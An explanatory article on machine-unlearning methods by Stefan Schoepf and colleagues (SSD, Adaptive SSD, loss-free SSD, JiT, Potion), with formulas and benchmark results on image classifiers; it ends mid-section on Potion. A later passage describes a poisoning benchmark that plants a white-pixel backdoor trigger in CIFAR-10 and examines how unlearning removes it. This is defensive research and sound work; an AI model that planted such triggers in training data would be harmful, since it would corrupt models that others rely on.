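# Stefan Schoepf on machine unlearning and Selective Synaptic Dampening

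## Who Stefan Schoepf is and what machine unlearning tries to do

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained machine-learning model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, without training the whole model again. The model's owner does this by changing its parameters, the numbers set during training. Stefan Schoepf, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has published unlearning methods since 2023, mostly with Jack Foster and Alexandra Brintrup and mostly for models that sort images into classes. Schoepf names private, copyrighted, erroneous, outdated and poisoned data (data an attacker has tampered with) as candidates for removal.

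The word "unlearning" goes back to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, and the early work had a legal motive. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, traces that motive to Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a company to delete their data. Deletion is easy enough when each person's data is in a separate record, such as an e-mail account. But in a neural network, every training example slightly changes the same parameters, and nobody can tell afterwards how much each person's data changed each one.

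### Schoepf's career and share in the papers

Schoepf came to machine unlearning through research on supply chains. A master's degree at ETH Zürich in management, technology and economics included a stay at Brintrup's Supply Chain AI Lab in Cambridge, where Schoepf later returned for a doctorate. Before the doctorate, Schoepf also worked as a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group in Zürich and co-founded a start-up with money from the European Space Agency's business incubator. An older profile from C2D3, Cambridge's centre for data science, describes the doctoral project as a study of software agents that each represent one company in a supply chain. Part of the project was to study how to remove outdated information from such a system, for example when a supplier leaves, which is presumably what led Schoepf to unlearning.

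Schoepf then worked at IBM Research and Google DeepMind. The IBM internship was on automated red teaming of language models, which means using software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. At DeepMind, Schoepf was first an intern and then a part-time student researcher. In July 2026, Schoepf's department at Cambridge, the Institute for Manufacturing, still listed Schoepf as a PhD candidate.

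Foster and Schoepf contributed equally to the early papers on Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) and its label-free variant, LFSSD. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced SSD, and *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) describes LFSSD. Just in Time unlearning (JiT), a method for owners who no longer have the rest of the training data, is more Foster's work. Schoepf is third of the six authors on its paper, *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025).

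Schoepf is first author of the other three. *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) introduces Adaptive SSD (ASSD), which means users don't have to search for good settings. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists Schoepf first on Potion, a 2024 method against poisoned data. The most recent method, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), came out of the Google DeepMind internship and was presented at the 2026 ICLR conference.

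### Forgetting one face

A person might ask to be removed from a classifier that identifies people from photographs of their faces. Foster and colleagues tested this case on 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities from Pinterest. The photographs of the person to be removed, about 167 on average, make up the forget set. The rest make up the retain set, on which the model should keep working as before.

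The obvious remedy is to discard the forget set and train a new model from scratch on the retain set. Because this retrained model has learned nothing from the person's photographs, the field uses it as the standard for every quicker method. But each request takes a full training run, with many passes over the retain set, while a calculation over the forget set alone involves only about one photograph in a hundred. The owner also has to keep the whole training set for as long as the model is in use. For a large language model, Liu points out, just finding everything that has to be removed can take a great deal of work.

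Retraining is quick on the benchmarks in this literature. Foster and colleagues retrained a ResNet18, an image network with 11 million parameters, in between five and thirty minutes. Few owners of a model that size would need unlearning. Researchers test on small models because they can readily retrain them and compare the result with the unlearned model. They hope the methods carry over to models that are expensive to retrain.

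Model owners can reduce the computation needed for retraining if they split the training set into parts in advance and train a separate model on each. They can then retrain only the model whose part held the unwanted data. Foster and colleagues wanted a method for existing models trained without this preparation.

A formal version of the goal exists too. Two training runs with different random seeds give slightly different parameters, so "the retrained model" is really a distribution over models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, quote a definition from 2021. Take any set $R$ of possible models. Let $p(R)$ be the probability that retraining without the forget set produces a model in $R$, and $q(R)$ the probability that the unlearning method produces one. The method achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every such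 $R$ and whatever the training set and forget set,

$$p(R)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,q(R)+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearned models and the retrained models have exactly the same distribution. Small values mean that an observer could hardly tell which procedure had produced a given model. Neither SSD nor any method that Foster and colleagues compared it with comes with a proof of this kind.

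The definition often requires less than people want. Suppose the forget set holds only ten of the person's 167 photographs. A model retrained without those ten still learns the face from the other 157, so under the definition the unlearned model should still recognise the person. Triantafillou and colleagues, three of whom also worked on REM, want to call this narrower task "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole person using only those ten examples, so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on any photograph of that face. If the forget set contains all 167, the two tasks are the same. The literature has mostly used "unlearning" for both.

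### Measuring success

Researchers rarely estimate the distributions in the formula, but the organisers of an unlearning challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference came close. They asked entrants to produce 512 unlearned face-image models and compared these with 512 secretly retrained ones. According to Liu, retraining scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and a simple baseline about 0.06.

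Foster and colleagues used the less computationally demanding measures common in 2023. They recorded the running time and the model's accuracy on the retain set and the forget set, and they ran a membership inference attack (MIA), a test that predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. This version is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, whose only input is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. The score is the percentage of the forget set that the attack classifies as training data.

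A score of zero on both forget-set measures can be a bad result, as Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues explain in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* Their example is a classifier with a class for aeroplanes, from which someone wants to remove the Boeing aircraft. A model that had never trained on a Boeing would still classify most of them as aeroplanes, because it has learned from other aircraft what an aeroplane looks like. If the unlearned model labels every Boeing a mushroom, it must still be able to distinguish Boeings from other aircraft, and its errors reveal what its owner wanted to hide. Chundawat and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after the way trying to suppress something can draw attention to it. It is a form of over-forgetting, which means changing a model more than retraining would, and so damaging it or revealing what was removed.

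In 2020 the theorist Vitaly Feldman proposed a score for how much a model's prediction on an example depends on having trained on it. The score is the probability that a model gives the example its training label when trained with it, minus the same probability when trained without it. For an ordinary picture of an aeroplane the difference is close to zero, because the model can learn to recognise it from the other aeroplanes. For a picture of a cat labelled "chair" the difference is large, because no model would make that mistake without having trained on the picture. By the formal definition, unlearning should remove this difference and change nothing else.

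Foster and colleagues removed 100 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained a ResNet18 without them. The retrained model still classified 94.1% of the removed images correctly, compared with 95.3% for the original, so an unlearning method that reduced this accuracy to zero would have seriously damaged the model.

The same experiment also shows that the attack is unreliable. It classified 74% of those 100 images as training data for the retrained model, which had never trained on them. In the face experiment, it identified only 34% of the person's photographs as training data for the original model, which had trained on all of them. The score therefore mostly reflects how confident the model is, and a low score does not prove that nothing of the data is left. Scores also can't be compared across papers. Foster and colleagues and Chundawat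 and colleagues both removed the pictures of rockets from a broader class of vehicles and retrained a ResNet18, and Foster and colleagues used the other group's attack code. Yet the retrained model scored about 4% in Foster's study and 52% in Chundawat's. The score is useful for little beyond comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one within a single study.

### The methods of mid-2023

When Foster and Schoepf began their work, the best-performing methods all trained the model a little further on retained data. The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues training on that data alone in the hope that the influence of the rest fades.

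Bad Teacher, the method of Chundawat and colleagues, uses two "teacher" networks. One is the original model and the other is a network with random parameters that has learned nothing. A "student" starts as a copy of the original and then trains to match the good teacher's output on a sample of retained data and the useless teacher's output on the forget set. For an input $x$ the loss is

$$L = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)) + l\,\mathrm{KL}(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)),$$

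where $l$ is 1 for an example in the forget set and 0 otherwise, $T_s$, $T_d$ and $S$ are the outputs of the good teacher, the random teacher and the student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed two methods in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. Later papers use the name Amnesiac for the one that needs no training log, which gives the forget set random wrong labels and trains the model for a few more rounds. UNSIR, by Ayush Tarun and co-workers, doesn't use the forget images. It generates noise patterns that maximize the model's error on the unwanted class, trains briefly on those patterns together with retained data to impair the model, and then repairs it by training on retained data alone.

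Foster and colleagues ran all of these on the face task and on a harder one, removing pictures of the sea from a broader class of natural scenes. The figures are percentages for ResNet18.

| | Face: retain accuracy | Face: forget accuracy | Face: MIA | Sea: retain accuracy | Sea: forget accuracy | Sea: MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.5 | 97.8 | 34.4 | 82.4 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
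| Retrained model | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.3 | 91.5 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 72.5 | 82.7 | 62.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 0.0 |
| Amnesiac | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 81.1 | 46.8 | 4.5 |
| UNSIR | 99.9 | 90.5 | 8.5 | 80.8 | 95.5 | 80.4 |

On the face task, the target accuracy is zero because the retrained model was never trained on the person's name. Every method except UNSIR comes close, but UNSIR has a harder task because it works without the person's photographs. The ranking does not hold for the sea pictures. The retrained model still classifies 91.5% of them as natural scenes, and Amnesiac halves that figure. Bad Teacher reduces the attack's score to zero, compared with 52 after retraining, which looks a lot like the results for the Boeing and the mushroom. Fine-tuning stays nearer the target but loses ten points of accuracy on everything else.

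These results come from researchers testing rivals' methods, so they warrant some caution. In Chundawat and colleagues' own run of the sea task, Bad Teacher scored 84% on the forget set, compared with 83% for retraining. But even in that run, the attack scored 42% on the unlearned model and 88% on the retrained one.

Only a few methods avoided further training. The best known was Fisher Forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto introduced in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019). It estimates each parameter's importance, meaning how strongly the model's loss depends on it, and adds random noise to the parameters, with more noise where a parameter matters more to the forget set than to the retain set. The method needs no repair phase, but its results were poor. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove the rockets from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, it took almost eight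 hours, compared with half an hour for retraining, and left the model with 1.2% accuracy on the retain set, about the same as random guessing. SSD also uses importance estimates but doesn't add noise.

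## Selective Synaptic Dampening and its first two revisions, 2023 to early 2024

Foster and colleagues released Selective Synaptic Dampening in 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2024. Feldman and others had argued that large networks memorise individual training examples, and other research suggested that parameters in the later layers specialise in particular features. The method relies on a conjecture drawn from this work, that some parameters matter a great deal to a few examples and very little to the rest of the data. Shrinking only those parameters should make the model lose the few examples and keep its general abilities. A face classifier, for example, would still detect that a photograph shows a person but could no longer tell that the person is Jane Smith.

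### How SSD selects and shrinks parameters

To find such parameters, SSD needs a number for how much each one matters to a given set of examples. Like Fisher Forgetting, it takes this number from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near the minimum of the loss, where a well-trained model should be, the diagonal entry for a parameter equals the second derivative of the loss. If the loss curves steeply in one parameter, even a small change to it does a lot of harm. Second derivatives are expensive to compute for millions of parameters, but the same entry can come from first derivatives, which training software computes anyway. For a parameter $\theta_i$ and a dataset $D$, the importance is the average squared gradient of the loss $L$:

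$$F_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The crudest way to use this number would be to set every parameter with any importance to the forget set to zero. Foster and colleagues rejected this because nearly every parameter has some importance to the forget set, so the model would lose everything else too. In SSD a parameter has to pass a test first. Its importance to the forget set $D_f$ must be more than $\alpha$ times its importance to the whole training set $D$. SSD then multiplies it by a factor $\beta$ and leaves all other parameters alone:

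$$\theta_i \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_i \quad\text{if } F_i(D_f)>\alpha F_i(D),\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\,1\right).$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, which sets how specialised a parameter has to be, and $\lambda$, which sets how strongly SSD shrinks it. Capping $\beta$ at 1 ensures that no parameter grows.

Take $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, and a weight of 0.5 that is 25 times as important to the forget set as to the full data. It passes the test, $\beta$ is 1/25, and the weight becomes 0.02. If the ratio were 5, the weight would stay at 0.5. (The pseudocode in the paper has a slip here. It takes the smaller of the old weight and the shrunken one, which would leave every negative weight unchanged, since −0.5 is less than −0.02.)

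Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks weights instead of zeroing them to treat borderline cases more gently, but the paper's settings still shrink those weights heavily. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, every selected weight has a ratio above 10 and so loses more than 90% of its size. With the face classifier's settings, $\alpha=50$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a selected weight keeps at most 0.2% of its value, which is very close to pruning (setting weights to zero). The remainder may still matter. When Schoepf and colleagues later tried many values of $\lambda$, accuracy dropped sharply only at exactly zero, which they attributed to dead neurons. But their search also varied $\alpha$, so the drop may come partly from trials in which a low $\alpha$ selected far too many weights.

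SSD compares the forget set with the whole training set, not with the retain set. The owner can therefore compute $F(D)$ once after training, store it and delete the data, and each later request takes only one pass over the forget set. However, this comparison also limits the ratio $F_i(D_f)/F_i(D)$. If the forget set makes up a share $s$ of the training data, $F_i(D)$ is at least $s\,F_i(D_f)$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/s$. At $\alpha=10$, SSD would therefore change no parameters if the forget set held a tenth or more of the training data. Foster and colleagues tested only smaller forget sets and left larger ones to future work.

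That limit follows from the formula, which squares each example's gradient before averaging. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* that the released code instead averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them. For two examples with gradients of 1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0. The code's importance estimates are therefore biased. They also depend on how the examples happen to be grouped into batches, although the SSD paper presents the method as deterministic.

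Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code and kept the old settings. Accuracy on a removed class, which had hardly varied between trained models, then varied with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The published values of $\alpha$ probably suit the original code rather than the formula.

### Results and failures on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet18 and on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a larger image network with 85 million parameters. They searched for good settings with 50 automated trials on only two of the classes, then used those settings for all the others. One was the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Removing it from ResNet18 changed 1.7% of the parameters. Accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.27% to 74.54%, accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and the membership inference attack's score fell from 93.4% to 2.2%, close to the retrained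 model's 1.0%.

SSD was also fast. It took 120 seconds on the rocket test, which had taken Fisher Forgetting almost eight hours. Loading the model and measuring the result took about 111 of those seconds, so SSD itself needed about nine. In a similar test, more than four-fifths of SSD's own time was spent computing the importances for the full training set, which the owner does only once. Bad Teacher was about as fast, but it needs retained data for every request.

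The result for the rocket class is one of SSD's better ones, and the appendix of the same paper includes much worse ones. In the table below, "class" means a whole class of CIFAR-100 or of CIFAR-20, which groups the same pictures into 20 broader classes. "Subclass" means one kind of picture within a CIFAR-20 class. All figures are percentages.

| Data removed | Network | Retain accuracy: original | Retain accuracy: SSD | Forget accuracy: SSD | Forget accuracy: retrained | MIA: SSD | MIA: retrained |
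|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, class | ResNet18 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Baby, class | ResNet18 | 76.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Lamp, class | ViT | 88.8 | 89.1 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Electrical devices, class | ViT | 95.7 | 95.8 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| Sea, subclass | ResNet18 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 75.4 | 91.5 | 21.8 | 52.1 |
| Baby, subclass | ResNet18 | 82.5 | 79.3 | 8.9 | 80.0 | 1.4 | 44.8 |
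| Sea, subclass | ViT | 95.7 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 82.2 | 66.0 |
| 100 random images | ResNet18 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 72.7 | 74.2 |

On the sea pictures, SSD's forget accuracy on ResNet18 was about the same as Bad Teacher's and well below the retrained model's, though the attack's score was at least above zero. SSD forgot far too much of the baby subclass. The retrained model still classified 80% of the baby pictures as people, while the model after SSD classified only 9% that way. Foster and colleagues criticised Amnesiac, which scored 38% on the same task, for this kind of result.

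SSD also sometimes removed too little. The ViT still correctly classified more than half of the electrical devices it was supposed to have forgotten, yet the attack identified barely 1% of them as training data. The attack's score alone would therefore have made the unlearning look successful.

SSD did the most damage to the rest of a model when it removed the baby class of CIFAR-100, where retain accuracy fell to 44%. Foster and colleagues note under the table that raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 brings retain accuracy back to 73%, and the model still forgets the class. Nobody could have known to use that setting from the rocket experiments. An owner who had deleted the training data, as SSD allows, would need other labelled images to notice the drop in accuracy.

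Accuracy collapsed again under SSD in the later paper on Just in Time unlearning, when Foster and colleagues removed one person from a face classifier built on VGG11, an older image network. SSD reduced accuracy on everyone else from 94.0% to 55.8%, while Bad Teacher kept it at 93.7%. The researchers had again chosen settings on a single class and reused them, reasonably arguing that an owner can't know in advance what people will ask to have removed. Other researchers have since reported that SSD also does serious damage on poisoned data.

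Foster and colleagues had named the sensitivity to settings as a limitation from the start, along with the lack of a formal guarantee. They also expected a limit on the number of requests, because SSD has no repair phase and damage adds up until the model's performance on retained data declines. They did not measure how many requests that would take. Each request also changes the model, so the stored importances go out of date. They thought this fairly harmless, because the worst outcome would be to protect some parameters that no longer need it.

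### Setting the threshold from the amount of data

Adaptive SSD addresses SSD's sensitivity to $\alpha$. Schoepf and colleagues observed that each task has a range of values that work. SSD damages the model if $\alpha$ is below this range and removes too little if $\alpha$ is above it. The range is about 10 to 80 for the rocket class of CIFAR-100, but only about 5 to 25 for the rocket subclass of CIFAR-20, which has the same images. A fixed value is therefore likely to fall outside the range for some task.

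ASSD sets $\lambda$ to 1 and decides how many parameters to change instead of how specialised they have to be. It ranks all parameters by the ratio $F_i(D_f)/F_i(D)$ and takes $\alpha$ from the $p$-th percentile of that ranking, where

$$p=100-\log\!\left(1+100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right).$$

ASSD changes the parameters above the percentile. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as in most programming libraries, removing 1% of the training data changes 0.69% of the parameters, and removing 10% changes 2.40%. With base 10, the figures would be 0.30% and 1.04%. The paper also prints the ratio upside down, with the full importance on top. Taken literally, that would set $\alpha$ by the parameters that matter least to the forget set, so the version above must be the intended one.

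In both cases the share grows much more slowly than the forget set. Schoepf and colleagues give two reasons. Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, and similar examples probably share the parameters that memorise them, so removing all the rockets together should need fewer changes than removing them one at a time. These are reasons to expect the curve to flatten, but they don't determine its exact shape. The authors think a general guarantee is unattainable and rely on experiments to show that the rule works.

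ASSD works well for removing whole classes. The baby and rocket classes each make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so ASSD changes the same number of parameters for both. After it removed "baby", ResNet18 kept 76.1% accuracy on the remaining classes. ASSD also left the ViT unable to recognise any lamps or electrical devices. In some tasks where SSD's settings already fitted, ASSD lost slightly more accuracy than SSD. For example, when removing natural scenes from ResNet18, accuracy on the retained data was 79.3% with ASSD and 82.3% with SSD.

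On subclasses the rule made over-forgetting worse. ResNet18 recognised 34% of the sea pictures after ASSD, compared with 75% after SSD and 91% after retraining. On the ViT, accuracy on the baby subclass was 94% after SSD and 93% after retraining, but 41% after ASSD. Schoepf and colleagues describe the sea results as stronger unlearning, which is true only if lower accuracy on the forget set is always better. Judged against the retrained model, most of these results are worse than SSD's. It's hard to see how the rule could avoid this, since $p$ depends only on the size of the forget set. For the same 500 rocket pictures, it changes the same share of parameters whether or not similar pictures remain in their class.

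### Wrong labels in delivery data

ASSD was meant to repair models trained on wrong labels, a practical problem in supply chains, where people often enter data by hand in spreadsheets and make mistakes. Even the ten most widely used machine-learning datasets contain 3.3% wrong labels on average, according to an earlier study that Schoepf and colleagues cite. Unlearning is one way to repair a model when someone finds the mistakes after training but doesn't know the right labels. Methods that teach the model random answers are a poor fit because the order behind a wrong label is real, and the model should predict its outcome correctly. If someone recorded an early delivery as "on time", teaching the model that it was late does not help.

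Schoepf and colleagues used real orders for clothing, sports goods and electronics from an e-commerce company to train three small networks to predict whether a delivery would be early, on time or late. They gave between 0.25% and 10% of the training records a random wrong label, trained the networks on the result and then passed exactly the mislabelled records to ASSD as the forget set. They repeated this for 100 random choices of errors at each error rate and tested on the most recent fifth of the orders. They compared ASSD with retraining on the correct records and with one extra round of fine-tuning on them. These are the average test accuracies, in per cent, for the largest network, which has five layers of 250 neurons.

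| Wrong labels | Trained with errors | Fine-tuned | ASSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85.95 | 85.94 | 85.98 | 86.19 |
| 1% | 86.00 | 86.21 | 86.61 | 86.77 |
| 2.5% | 86.18 | 86.11 | 87.10 | 86.48 |
| 5% | 86.39 | 86.34 | 86.86 | 86.64 |
| 7.5% | 86.51 | 86.60 | 85.36 | 86.85 |
| 10% | 86.56 | 86.54 | 82.53 | 86.73 |

With 1% of the labels wrong, ASSD recovered about four-fifths of what retraining would have gained. In the smallest network, with two layers of 50 neurons, it recovered only about a quarter. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more room to memorise wrong labels, which leaves more for unlearning to remove. With 10% of the labels wrong, the largest network lost four points, while the two smaller ones stayed within about 0.1 points of where they started. The researchers attribute this loss to the number of changes ASSD makes without a repair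 phase, and add that a company with this many wrong labels should look at how it collects data.

In the first column of figures, the network oddly did slightly better the more wrong labels it trained on, rising from 85.95% to 86.56%. The errors evidently did little harm, and retraining without them never improved the network by as much as 0.8 points. ASSD also beat the retrained model with 2.5% and 5% wrong labels, which is good for the company but means that ASSD was not imitating retraining. Schoepf and colleagues think that exposure to some errors during training may make the model more robust. Alternatively, ASSD may help partly by shrinking overspecialised weights in general, whether or not they hold memorised errors. Running ASSD on an equally large set of correctly labelled records would have tested this, but the paper does not include that control. The results at low error rates are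 encouraging, but the wrong labels in this task left little damage for ASSD to repair.

### Importance without labels

SSD and ASSD both compute importance from the loss, which requires the correct label for every example. Those labels may not be available. For example, a company might want to remove a catalogue of copyrighted images from a model as a precaution, without knowing how the training set labelled them or whether it contained them. Loss-free SSD is for such cases, and replaces only the measure of importance, keeping SSD's test and its factor $\beta$.

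The replacement comes from research on continual learning, where the aim is to protect old knowledge while a model learns something new. It measures how much the model's output moves when one parameter changes slightly. Suppose each parameter $\theta_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$. The output $f(x)$ for an input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\sum_i\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_i},$$

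so the size of the gradient shows how much each parameter matters. A classifier has one output per class, and a separate gradient for each of 100 outputs would be slow. Foster and colleagues therefore combine the outputs into a single number, the sum of their squares, and average the absolute value of its gradient over the $N$ examples:

$$\Omega_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert_2^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

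This takes about as long to compute as SSD's version, but the scales differ because SSD squares its gradients and LFSSD does not. A parameter whose gradients are four times as large on the forget set as on the full data has a ratio of 16 under SSD and 4 under LFSSD, so the same $\alpha$ is a stricter threshold in LFSSD.

The researchers tried five values of $\alpha$ on the rocket class of CIFAR-100, with ResNet18 and $\lambda=1$. The original model scored 76.3% on the retain set and 80.9% on the rockets.

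| Score in per cent | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=5$ | $\alpha=10$ | $\alpha=25$ | $\alpha=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy | 16.9 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Forget accuracy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.9 |
| MIA | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.4 |

Values from 5 to 25 work here. A value of 1 ruins the model, and at 50 the model still recognises most of the rockets. The table covers only one class, though, and the researchers had to choose different values for different kinds of task: 10 for CIFAR-100 classes and for subclasses, 5 for CIFAR-20 classes, and 3.5 for random images.

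Leaving out the labels did little harm when removing whole classes. LFSSD removed the lamps from the ViT completely, whereas SSD had left 37% accuracy on them. On the face task, LFSSD kept 98.2% accuracy on the other people, compared with SSD's 98.4%. Results were again worse on subclasses. After LFSSD, ResNet18 recognised 18% of the sea pictures and under 1% of the babies, compared with 91% and 80% after retraining. LFSSD still needs one pass over the whole training set, labelled or not, to compute the importances for comparison, so someone who has only the finished model and the examples to remove can't use it.

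## Unlearning with incomplete data: JiT, Potion and REM, 2024 to 2026

SSD and its two revisions need access to the training data at least once and a forget set that contains everything the owner wants to remove. But a company that buys a finished classifier may never see its training images, and one that finds a few tampered pictures in a dataset scraped from the web can rarely be sure it has found them all.

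### JiT: only the model and the forget set

Just in Time unlearning (JiT) is a method for zero-shot unlearning, where the owner has only the trained model and the forget set. Without other data, the owner can neither compare importances nor repair the model afterwards. Foster and colleagues therefore look only at how the model's output behaves around each forgotten example. JiT makes $N$ copies of an example $x$, adds random noise $\xi_i$ to each, and computes

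$$\ell(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x+\xi_i)\rVert_2}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert_2}.$$

Each term is the change in the output divided by the size of the noise that caused it, so $\ell$ estimates how steep $f$ is near $x$. JiT changes the parameters to reduce $\ell$ in a single pass through the forget set.

This causes forgetting because the model's output tends to have a narrow peak at a memorised example. If a model has memorised a picture of a cat labelled "chair", it gives that picture a high score for "chair" and similar pictures much lower ones. Flattening the function lowers the peak towards its surroundings. The decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to the other, moves closer to the example and eventually passes it. The function is already flat around an ordinary picture in the middle of its class, so the loss there is small and the model should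 hardly change. However, the formula doesn't rule out raising the surroundings instead, which would also reduce the loss but make the model recognise the example more firmly than before.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, had a title about Lipschitz regularization, which limits how fast a function's output can change with its input. The version published in 2025 starts from information theory instead. It ties an example's influence to the information the model gained from it, which is small if the model had already learned the same thing from other examples. The researchers derive the smoothing loss from this idea, but write that the theoretical link between forgetting and information needs more work.

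JiT did well on the VGG11 face classifier that SSD had badly damaged. The classifier kept 91.4% accuracy on the other people and recognised the removed person in only 1.9% of the photographs. JiT was much less reliable on the Vision Transformer. When used to remove whole classes of CIFAR-100, it left 52% accuracy on rockets, 78% on mushrooms and 94% on lamps, where retraining leaves zero. On subclasses it removed too much, reducing accuracy on the sea and baby pictures to zero, where retraining leaves more than 90%, and lowering accuracy on everything else by about eight points.

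Foster and colleagues also tested JiT on a network with about 300 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They compared it with Boundary Shrinking, an earlier zero-shot method that uses exact gradients where JiT uses noise. The original network scored 100% on the forget set and 86.0% on retained data. JiT reduced these scores to 10% and 83.6%, and Boundary Shrinking to 60% and 85.9%. The researchers consider JiT's result better, but they give no score for a retrained network, so it's unclear which method came closer to the target. JiT's speed advantage is clearer, since it ran more than five times as fast as Boundary Shrinking in the smaller tests.

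JiT is sensitive to its two settings, the amount of noise and the size of the training step. Foster and colleagues chose them with 250 automated trials for each kind of task. An owner with only the model and the forget set could not repeat that search, because they would have no retained data on which to measure the damage. The researchers also advise caution with networks that use batch normalization, which rescales each example using the others in its batch. The output for one picture then depends on the others, so JiT's measure of steepness no longer describes that picture alone.

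They limit their claims to classifiers. *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples* (Kravets and Namboodiri, 2025) has since extended Lipschitz regularization to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by smoothing its internal representations of both.

### Why retraining fails when some poison remains

JiT still assumes that the forget set is complete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for cases where it isn't. They turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the set, and labelled all 500 as class zero. A network trained on this data learns to assign other images with the white patch to class zero too. The patch is a poison trigger, a planted pattern that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer.

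Each unlearning method received between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images as its forget set, a share called the discovery rate. The researchers then tested whether the network labelled new images with the patch correctly, and how much accuracy it had lost on images without the patch. The forget set was a random sample of the poisoned images and contained no clean ones, so the test was easier than a real investigation would be.

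Retraining without the known poison had no effect on the trigger when less than 80% of the poison had been found. The undiscovered poisoned images were still in the retain set, and about a hundred of them were enough to teach the network the trigger again. Methods that train further on retained data failed for the same reason. In this setting, a model trained without any of the poison is therefore a better standard than one retrained without the known poison. Researchers can produce such a model only because they planted the poison themselves.

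SSD was the exception, removing the trigger with only 10% of the poison known, because it edits weights directly and never trains on the contaminated data. The undiscovered images do enter its importance estimate for the full dataset, but they are such a small part of the average that they do little to protect the trigger from removal. However, SSD also substantially reduced accuracy on clean images, by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

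SSD failed completely on a second task, called interclass confusion, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. To find out why, they examined the ratios that SSD uses to select weights. A few weights had ratios of around 800 with the poison, but none reached 200 with the swapped labels, which suggests that the confusion was spread over many weights.

A different approach is to find the rest of the poisoned data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that traces as little as one misclassified test image back to the training examples most responsible for the error, then retrains the model without them. This works only if the tracing finds enough of the poisoned data, and it still requires a full training run.

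### Potion: removing a trigger from a few known examples

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to keep SSD's success against triggers while reducing the damage, which they blamed on errors in the importance estimates. If an error makes a weight's estimated importance to the full data close to zero, the ratio that SSD tests becomes very large, and SSD shrinks the weight even if the rest of the model depends on it.

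Potion starts from LFSSD's importance measure, which uses the squared length of the model's output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\lVert f\rVert_2^2}{\partial\theta_i}=2\,\lVert f\rVert_2\,\frac{\partial\lVert f\rVert_2}{\partial\theta_i},$$

so the square multiplies each example's gradient by twice the length of its output, and examples with large outputs dominate the average. Potion drops the square and uses the length itself. In a simulation with random outputs, this produced fewer extreme importances than the square, the cube or the square root.

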